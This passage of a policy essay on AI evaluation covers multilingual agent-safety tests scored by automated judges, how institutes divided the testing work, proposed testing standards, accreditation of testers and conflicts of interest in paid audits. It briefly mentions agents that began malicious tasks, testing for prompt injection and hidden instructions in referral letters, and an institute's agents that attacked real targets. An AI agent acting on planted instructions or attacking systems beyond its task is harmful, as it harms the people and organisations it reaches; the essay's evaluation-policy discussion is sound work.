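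One agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average across languages and the other about 23%. These rates don't measure safety alone, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Some failures may have been due to testers' mistakes, since a translator could change a name in the task but not in the tool that the agent had to use.

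With 156 tasks, an agent's pass rate in one language has a margin of error of about 8 points. The differences between many of the languages are no larger than that, so the exercise is poor evidence of which languages agents are safest in.

The judges did worse than in the earlier exercise. One disagreed with the annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Random guessing would lead to disagreement on about 50%. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in most of the categories tested. The second judge's developer says that it supports only English, which may explain some of its disagreement with the annotators.

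In one task, the user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the automated judges treated the request as harmless. In other cases, an agent started on a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. Annotators failed the agent because it had started the task, while some judges passed it because it had not finished. The judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the annotators. Because the error varies by language, an institute has to check the judge against people in each language rather than add a fixed number of points to every country's result.

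Members also improved the method. In February, Japan's annotators could see the judge's verdicts, which could have influenced their own. In July, Singapore kept the verdicts on a separate sheet. The judge also had to work out what kind of task it was marking, which the testers already knew, so France tried a prompt that asked only how the agent had behaved.

### Who ran the tests

An institute that runs the model can try another judge or repeat a suspicious result, while one that only receives the answers can mark them and object. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines how the three exercises divided this work. It uses 29 records, one for each institute in each exercise, with none for the US in the third because it did not take part. Each record covers whether the institute led or designed any of the work, whether it ran models itself, how well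 the test worked in its language, and what credit it received. Three researchers coded every record separately and settled their differences by discussion.

| Institute | Exercises with a recorded role | Exercises it led or co-led | Exercises in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| UK | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| US | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 |
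| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Every institute that led an exercise also ran models in it. Kenya and Canada have no documented runs. Kenya marked and analysed answers in Kiswahili in February 2025, and its role in the design grew in July, when it also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own method. Of the four institutes that contributed substantially to the July design but did not lead the exercise, only Kenya ran no models.

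Money may not explain the division of work, since Canada is a rich country and its role was much the same as Kenya's. Canadian staff translated and marked Cantonese and Farsi and helped to analyse the hacking results. Canada may have offered its language skills and been glad to leave the computing to others. Kenya may have done the same, or it may have lacked the computers, the staff or an invitation. The published reports can't settle this because they record who did what, but not what anyone asked for or turned down.

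The reports may also leave things out. Adan and colleagues use "not documented" to mean that nobody reported a run, not that no run took place. The pilot's report names only its three leaders, so seven of the 29 records are essentially blank. Reports that the leaders largely wrote may describe the leaders' own work more fully. The researchers plan to conduct interviews, which would help.

They also point out that in July the scoring was least reliable in languages whose speakers had little control over the tools. India is not a member, so no Indian institute had a say in the Telugu or Hindi tests, and Kenya did not run the Kiswahili ones. The paper does not claim this was the cause, and there is reason to doubt it, because in February the judge disagreed with people most often in Japanese, although Japan had co-led that exercise and run its own tests. Scarce training data is a more likely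 cause of the unreliable scoring in Telugu and Kiswahili. But an institute with its own set-up could have replaced a bad judge without asking anyone.

They propose that each participant get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the work, and have the right to publish and to reuse the material. Some of this would be easy to provide. Both models in the February language tests are open, and the prompts are in Moonshot's public repository, so Kenya could repeat its part if it had the computing power. The July report doesn't name its models, so nobody outside the Network can repeat its tests.

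### What the members agree on

The Network's members met in San Diego in December 2025, and two months later Britain, its coordinator for 2026, published the results. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement. Testers should first decide what they want to find out, then use that to choose whether to test a model's best performance or its ordinary performance. They should check transcripts for faults, report uncertainty and design tests that resemble real use. Reports should describe each evaluation separately, give enough detail for others to repeat it, and state the main findings in language non-specialists can follow. Evaluations should also take account of different languages and cultures.

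Few testers would object to any of that. The disagreements are in the five questions that members left open:

- whether every test needs a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to harm
- what to do first when money and time are short
- which details to withhold
- how strict a report template should be
- how to test a whole system instead of a model

The July 2026 guide is more specific, distinguishing between how a model produces its answers and how testers mark them. Testers should always mark every model by the same criteria and with the same judge, but they can vary the conditions for producing answers if they want each model's best performance. By this rule, all three SQuAD scores from the pilot were legitimate, but they measured different things.

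The guide also tells testers not to refine their prompts on the questions they will use for the final score, so that they don't fit the prompts to those questions. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using a handful of questions to explore, 70–80% to refine the prompts and 20–30% for the score. With 300 questions, that might mean 5, 220 and 75. Scoring on fewer questions makes the result less precise. For a model that gets 80% right, the margin of error is about 4.5 points on 300 questions and 9 points on 75. A small institute would need many more questions to follow the advice and still tell two good models apart.

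It covers only existing tests that software or an LLM judge can mark, and excludes red teaming and the interpretation of results. It covers agents only briefly, although the judges did worst in the exercise on agents. Members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

Some members have published their own answers to the open questions. France advises testers to ask first what decision a result could change, and to start with light tests that show whether deeper ones are worthwhile. Canada's industry department, ISED, argues in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators should give readers enough information to understand and trust a result, and withhold only sensitive material, such as weapons-related questions and working jailbreaks. If other institutes adopted that position,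 outsiders could check far more of their work than they can now.

### Singapore's proposed standard

Network guidance is not binding, and a hospital's contract is unlikely to mention it. A formal international standard is easier for buyers to cite. Singapore has proposed one, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI. It presented the proposal in April 2026 at a meeting of the international committee on AI standards. IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) describes it as the first international standard for testing such systems, intended to produce results that others can reproduce and compare.

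It is still at an early stage. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, lists it as an approved project with a draft from a working group. It will be a technical specification, a type of document ISO uses when a subject is still developing.

The proposed standard covers only systems that take text and return text, according to *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, a notice from the British standards body BSI. It treats red teaming as attacks through prompts, which excludes methods such as poisoning a model's training data, and it treats benchmarking and red teaming as complementary.

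The notice also says that the standard will set out what testers need to consider but will not fix quantities such as a minimum number of prompts. This is sensible for a document that has to suit both a shop's chatbot and a bank's, but it limits how comparable the results can be. The British and American teams in the pilot could probably both have followed such a standard and still have scored the same model at 73 and 83. The standard's main benefit would be to make each team record its prompt, length limit and method of extracting answers, so readers could see why the scores differ.

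MLCommons, which makes AILuminate, says it is contributing to the standard and describes the work as defining good benchmarks. Its experience is useful, but its own benchmarks could gain from a definition close to its practice, and national standards bodies should keep that in mind when they comment on the draft.

### One method or several

A shared method makes it easier to compare models, and the February exercise showed that it saves time. But the pilot's most useful discovery came from institutes using different settings. Singapore's score of 89.9% looked plausible on its own, and the teams looked for a fault only because two other institutes had run the same test and got higher scores.

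Suppose each team has a 10% chance of making a serious mistake in its set-up. If one team does the work for every country, there is a 10% chance that they all publish a wrong number, with no conflicting result to reveal the mistake. If three teams work separately, the chance that at least one makes a mistake rises to about 27%, but the chance that all three do is only 0.1%. If only one or two make a mistake, the scores will nearly always disagree and somebody will investigate.

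This assumes that the teams' mistakes are unrelated, which is too optimistic. Institutes that use the same public benchmark share the errors in its answer key. They may also share code. The British, Australian and EU teams in the July exercise all used the American institute's version of Cybench. Their agreement is good evidence that they ran the code in the same way, but it can't reveal an error in the code.

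Testing a model separately in each institute takes a lot of effort. The pilot needed weekly meetings over about two months to compare results on three well-known public benchmarks, and few institutes could do that for every model. Each institute also needs access to the model. That was easy in the exercises with open models, but the dispute over Britain's access in autumn 2026 showed that a second tester of an unreleased American model can drop out quickly.

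The institutes could get most of the benefit of two full test runs with less work. They could share the questions, the marking criteria and a common log format, and let one institute run the full test. A second institute would then rerun perhaps a tenth of the questions with software it had written or set up itself, and publish its result next to the first. On a test like GSM8K, which has 1,319 problems, a tenth is about 130. If the first institute has already published its result for each problem, a fault that wrongly marks down 6% of the answers would show up as about eight conflicting marks, which two people could review in an afternoon.

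The Network's members could also take turns as the second institute. If Kenya or Canada took the role, the lead institute would get an independent check, and the others would learn whether the missing runs had been left out by choice.

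## Judging who is a competent tester

If the hospital pays a firm to test its chatbot, it has to choose between firms whose work it can't easily judge. Suppose one firm quotes £5,000 and another £40,000. The first plans to run garak and a public set of harmful prompts, which takes an afternoon. The second plans to spend three weeks with the nurses, the leaflets and the booking system. Both will deliver a report and describe it as assurance. Managers who can't tell the difference will tend to pick the cheaper firm, and careful firms will lose business. The economist George Akerlof argued that this happens in markets where only the seller knows the quality.

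Alex Leung, a co-founder of the testing firm Vulcan, said in The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) that many testers may simply run open-source datasets or generic jailbreak prompts against a client's system. He called that a useful starting point but "not enough", because testing has to fit the application, its tools, its data and the threats it faces. Leung sells customised testing, so he gains if buyers agree with him. Singapore's pilot supports his view, though, since most of its testers did not rely on standard benchmarks.

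### Singapore's accreditation programme

The AI Verify Foundation launched its AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 14 October 2026 to help buyers identify capable firms. The foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* describes two assessments. In the first, the foundation checks each testing service a firm claims to offer against guidelines such as IMDA's Starter Kit. In the second, it examines the firm's track record, finances and capacity, and whether the firm can do everything it advertises. Firms must also commit to doing business in Singapore. That condition has little to do with competence and suggests that the programme is partly meant to build a local industry.

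Firms pay no fees, and firms that sell only testing software don't qualify. Accreditation lasts 12 months, after which a firm has to apply again and show that its skills are up to date.

The first five accredited firms are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, stressed that the programme recognises specific competencies and that an accredited firm can't necessarily test every kind of AI system. A firm might have shown that it can check a chatbot's accuracy, but not that it can test for hidden instructions in referral letters. The hospital should therefore ask each firm for its accredited scope in writing.

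The foundation is open about what accreditation leaves out:

- *Risks outside the agreed scope.* These include newly emerging risks, differences between one deployment and another, and faults in connections to other companies' systems. For the hospital, that could exclude the link to the booking system, where a privacy failure would do most harm.
- *Later changes.* A test describes the chatbot on the day of the test. If the hospital switches to a newer model a month later, the report covers a product that no longer exists.
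- *The remaining risk.* The hospital still decides whether the chatbot is safe enough to use, and it answers for that decision.

Four of the five firms, AIDX, Knovel, Resaro and Vulcan, had already worked with the foundation. They handled nine of the 13 recent Global AI Assurance Sandbox tests listed in the AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026), and AIDX and Vulcan had also taken part in the earlier pilot. The foundation says the accreditation programme builds on lessons from the sandbox, and in its launch notice it thanks unnamed industry partners for feedback "in shaping AI TAP". Some of the accredited firms were probably among those partners, but the public record doesn't confirm it.

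This familiarity helps, since the foundation could judge the four firms on work it had seen instead of on an application form. But criteria that grew out of these firms' methods will suit them, and a newcomer with a different approach may find them harder to meet. The foundation could reduce this problem by publishing who commented on the criteria and what it changed as a result.

A firm's absence from the list also means little so far. Advai, Asenion and Ernst & Young showed interest in May but are not in the first batch. The foundation has named only the firms that passed, so the others may have failed, may still be waiting or may never have applied. Guardrails AI, which tested a clinical guidance chatbot at Changi General Hospital, isn't on the list either, although its experience is closer to this hospital's needs than most firms' experience is.

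Private bodies have begun to accredit testers too. In August 2026 CREST, an international cybersecurity non-profit, opened a scheme for firms that test the security of generative AI, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*. The scheme covers attacks such as prompt injection, so it would help the hospital choose a security tester but not someone to check fasting times.

### Britain's slower route

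The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compares three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance: professional certificates for individuals, quality marks for particular processes such as bias audits, and accreditation for whole firms. The government considered accreditation premature.

The government doubted it could write one set of requirements for all AI assurance firms because their work varies so much. Few standards existed to judge them by. Quality marks for processes had drawbacks too. Under the Common Criteria, an older scheme for security products, certification took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost. A mark could also lead people to think that experts agree on good practice when they don't. The roadmap excludes certification of AI products, so the hospital can't expect an official quality mark for chatbots.

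Ministers chose to start with individuals. In June 2026 a consortium chaired by BCS, the chartered institute for IT, began work on a voluntary code of ethics, a list of the skills different jobs need, and a map of the information testers need from clients. In *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), techUK expects a professional certificate to follow, probably for auditors first. The work responds to a shortage, as British firms had told the government they struggled to find people who combine technical, legal and governance skills.

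The government also created an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways of testing highly capable AI, and planned to invite the first applications in spring 2026. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), updated in late July, lists the fund as active but names no recipients. The fund's total is a sixth of AISI's budget for one year.

Singapore could move faster because its scheme covers less. It accredits firms only for technical tests of generative AI applications and judges them against guidelines that IMDA, the foundation's parent, wrote itself. The British concern still applies, since a buyer may take accreditation as a sign that experts have settled how to test a chatbot. Annual renewal limits the harm, because the foundation can change its criteria and require every firm to meet the new ones within a year.

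### A certified company and a tested chatbot

Britain has made more progress with certificates for companies that make or use AI. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to govern its AI. Certification bodies inspect companies against the standard, and the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) checks that those bodies are competent and impartial. On 17 November 2025 BSI (2025) announced that it was the first certifier to gain this accreditation. According to UKAS, six others in its first group were close behind and 12 more had applied.

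A management certificate and a product test cover different things. Suppose a company sells the hospital a ready-made chatbot. BSI's auditor asks who is responsible for it, how the company assesses risks and what happens after a complaint. The auditor learns that staff must run 200 test questions before each release, and sees records from the last four releases. The company passes the audit, but all 200 questions are in English, and the chatbot gives the wrong fasting time in Polish. A tester who questioned the chatbot in Polish would find the error. The same tester might never learn that another supplier, whose chatbot passed, skips its own tests whenever a release is late.

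Several kinds of approval now exist, and a supplier's website may display any of them.

| Approval | Who gives it | Who receives it | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Tester Accreditation Programme | AI Verify Foundation | A testing firm | Skill in particular tests of generative AI applications |
| CREST accreditation | CREST | A security-testing firm | Skill in security tests of generative AI |
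| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | BSI and other certifiers | A company that makes or uses AI | Orderly management of AI |
| UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 | UKAS | A certifier such as BSI | Competence and impartiality in certifying companies |
| Lead Auditor certificate | PECB | An individual | Knowledge of how to audit AI management |

The last of these five approvals is new. When the roadmap appeared, no UKAS-accredited organisation issued certificates in AI assurance skills, and PECB became the first in August 2026 (PECB, 2026). None of the five is evidence that a particular chatbot works.

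Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, tried to examine the management and the product together. Their prototype includes a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, and interview questions to help the assessor find out whether those people did their jobs. The assessor then uses a scoring guide to rate both the way the organisation built the system and the results it produced, and a template to report the findings with recommendations.

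The researchers tried the prototype on a large company's tool for labelling business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help. They also interviewed six experts. The process uncovered problems specific to each system, and the experts were broadly positive, although they judged how useful it seemed without using it themselves. The trials also showed that assessors need room to adapt the process and that timing matters. Two cases run by the method's inventors can't show whether another firm would find the same problems, which is what a buyer would most want to know. The team also didn't try to prove that well-managed projects produce better systems.

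### Who pays, who sets the scope and who publishes

A competent tester may still give its client a flattering result. In a hypothetical example, a firm earns £10,000 profit on each test. A client that passes returns once a year for four more years, while a client that fails goes elsewhere. Giving an honest fail therefore costs the firm £40,000 in future profit.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, compare this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate the securities they were selling, and could try another agency if they didn't get the top rating. Investors trusted ratings that did not reflect the risk of the underlying mortgages. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI and would gain from a bigger role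 for independent testers, but the history is well established.

They would require companies to pay into a common fund and have a separate administrator choose and pay the tester. American drug companies already pay fees towards the government's review of their medicines without choosing the reviewer. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a voluntary version, in which the leading developers contribute through their own association, the Frontier Model Forum. That would be quicker to set up than a fund that needs a law, but the companies could stop paying, and their association would help decide how the money is spent.

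The hospital wants an honest answer because it is paying to find faults in a chatbot that its own patients will use. The conflict of interest is stronger when a supplier pays for a report that it will show to customers, and the hospital should read such a report with that in mind.

Who sets the scope of a test can matter as much as who pays for it. A supplier that limits a test to general knowledge may get an excellent result for a chatbot that leaks appointment details. Kalkar and colleagues want testers to write down, before they begin, the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they need, and to justify any later change. They would also let a tester conclude that there was too little evidence to judge, so that a company couldn't improve its result by withholding information.

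UMass Chan Medical School's *Independence and Safeguards* includes three rules for assessments that applicants pay for. The fee doesn't depend on a good result, the assessors fix the scoring criteria before they see the system's answers, and the applicant can correct factual errors but has no control over the ratings. A hospital could copy all three into a contract with a testing firm.

Disagreements about publishing often arise once the client knows the result. Kalkar and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company and the body that oversees testers, and publishing a short statement of what the tester examined, the overall result and its limits. This would protect trade secrets but still tell the public about a failure. The pilot in Singapore did neither.

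The AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for testing the most powerful models. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, testers need at least the freedom to ask a model anything, and ideally access to its internals. They also need enough computing power and time to explore the model thoroughly. They must be free to decide the scope, the methods and how to present the results, and should be open about how they worked. Kalkar and colleagues add that, under the standard, anyone who owns equity in the developer, or whose immediate family does, should take no part in evaluating it.

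METR's staff helped to write AEF-1, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), yet METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol would have trouble meeting the standard because of its confidentiality agreement with OpenAI. It is also doubtful that AISI's few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it enough time to meet the standard. Both cases show that testers have little control over whether they comply, since the developer controls the access, the schedule and often the contract. AEF-1 is still useful to readers, who can check a published evaluation against each condition and discount the result where the testers had to compromise.

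In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. This could solve the access problem but worsen the independence problem, because evaluators who work alongside a company's staff for months may come to share their opinions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends rotating evaluators to limit this familiarity, and warns that a developer with too much control over evaluators' notes and records could undermine the assessment. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing have already appeared.

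American states have begun to set legal standards for the independence of AI testers. California passed a framework in September 2026 for recognising verifiers that show expertise, independence and documented methods, but it doesn't oblige any developer to use one. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to undergo yearly audits by auditors who are financially independent of them. Under a pilot in Connecticut, a company that passes verification can use the result to support its case in a civil lawsuit. This gives companies more reason to seek verification, but also to choose a lenient verifier.

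Governments can have conflicts of interest too. A June 2026 federal proposal would have CAISI license private verifiers of frontier models. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a body that oversees testers should not run tests itself. CAISI runs many tests, so it would be judging firms that do similar work and could be tempted to treat its own methods as the correct ones.

### Checking testers' finished work

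Accreditation can reduce testing firms' temptation to be lenient if the accreditor keeps checking their work afterwards. In the example above, leniency was worth £40,000 to the testing firm. If losing its accreditation would cost the firm £500,000 in future profit, leniency becomes unprofitable if the accreditor catches more than 8% of lenient reports. Kalkar and colleagues propose reviewing randomly chosen tests, high-stakes tests and tests that attract credible complaints. The AI Verify Foundation has described annual renewal but no such reviews.

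Competence is harder to judge from a report, because the report doesn't show the faults that the tester missed. Forensic laboratories address this with proficiency tests, in which staff analyse samples for which the organisers already know the correct results. Where possible, the organisers slip the samples into ordinary work so that staff don't make a special effort.

An accreditor could do the same with a chatbot. Suppose it builds one with 20 planted faults, such as an outdated leaflet, a leak that happens only in Polish and a booking tool with too many permissions. One firm finds 14 faults, another finds nine and a third finds three. The first firm's true detection rate could be roughly 45% to 90%, and the second's roughly 25% to 70%, so the test doesn't reliably rank them. The third firm's rate is probably below 40%, so the accreditor would have good reason to turn it down.

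The planted faults would have to stay secret, like the items in any held-out test, and somebody would have to keep adding new ones. Planting them is a good use of public money, as is writing new benchmark questions.

### The size of the market

Arguments for supporting the assurance market often include forecasts of its size. The British roadmap puts the UK market's gross value added, roughly what companies earn after paying their suppliers, at £1.01 billion in 2024 and says it could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to adopting AI. That would take growth of about 30% a year.

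According to the roadmap, third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the current market, so much of it is not independent testing. The foreword gives a figure of more than 524 companies, while the introduction gives an estimated 161 UK-based assurance firms, so the total depends heavily on what counts as assurance.

People who quote these figures usually have an interest in growth. The government published its forecast to support a policy for the industry. techUK, whose members include companies that sell assurance, repeats it. BSI, which sells accredited certificates, warned of a possible "wild west" in AI audits when it announced its own accreditation. None of them has much reason to look for a lower estimate, though that doesn't make them wrong.

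Errors also arise when figures are repeated. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the UK industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, but the roadmap they cite gives 2035. Reaching £18.8 billion by 2030 would require growth of about 63% a year. They also quote projections of up to $276 billion for the global market by 2030. Such a forecast depends on how many buyers will have to commission tests. No general British law requires the hospital to hire an outside tester, and California has set up its verifiers without requiring anyone to use them.

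### Should AISI build the industry?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity, want AISI to be central to a British assurance industry. They argue that the autumn dispute over access showed how easily AISI's work on unreleased models can stop, and that it can also be useful in other ways. Inspect could become the standard platform used by testing firms, which would lower costs for newcomers and give British firms staff who already know the software. AISI could also help set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, where the government may want domestic testers. UKAS would then certify firms that met the requirements, and departments could buy from the resulting list.

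The plan has advantages. AISI knows more about testing advanced AI than almost any potential buyer, and its help could make small firms better at their work. Domestic firms would still need that help if Washington interrupted the institute's access again.

The main objection is that the institute's staff can't do two jobs at once. If ten of its 100 or so technical staff moved to writing requirements and advising firms, the institute would lose roughly a tenth of its capacity to test models. It was still completing security repairs in the autumn after its agents attacked real targets. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn against overstretching technical staff, and would keep AISI out of funding research and leading the use of AI in public services.

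A broader role could also dilute the institute's security work. Ministers narrowed its remit to serious security risks in 2025, and the roadmap describes its scope in the same terms. Testing whether a chatbot gives the right fasting time is very different from testing whether a model helps with biological weapons. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that widening the mandate would take a deliberate political decision. An institute responsible for helping an industry grow might also hesitate to publish evidence that the industry's testers miss serious faults.

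The claim that no other public body is better placed than AISI to judge testers is only partly convincing. It is strongest for critical infrastructure, where the main worry is attacks and AISI has the relevant skills. For ordinary applications, Britain already has UKAS to accredit testers, the BCS consortium to define skills, and the National Physical Laboratory, which shares the roadmap's measurement work with AISI. Health regulators know more than any of these bodies about what a hospital chatbot must get right.

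A narrower version would keep most of the benefit. AISI could set security requirements for infrastructure, fund Inspect and its shared evaluations properly, and build some of the faulty systems that UKAS would need for proficiency tests. The full maintenance team that Arcadia Impact asked for would cost AISI little, and each improvement would reach every firm that uses the software. Coaching firms individually would take far more staff time and help only those firms.
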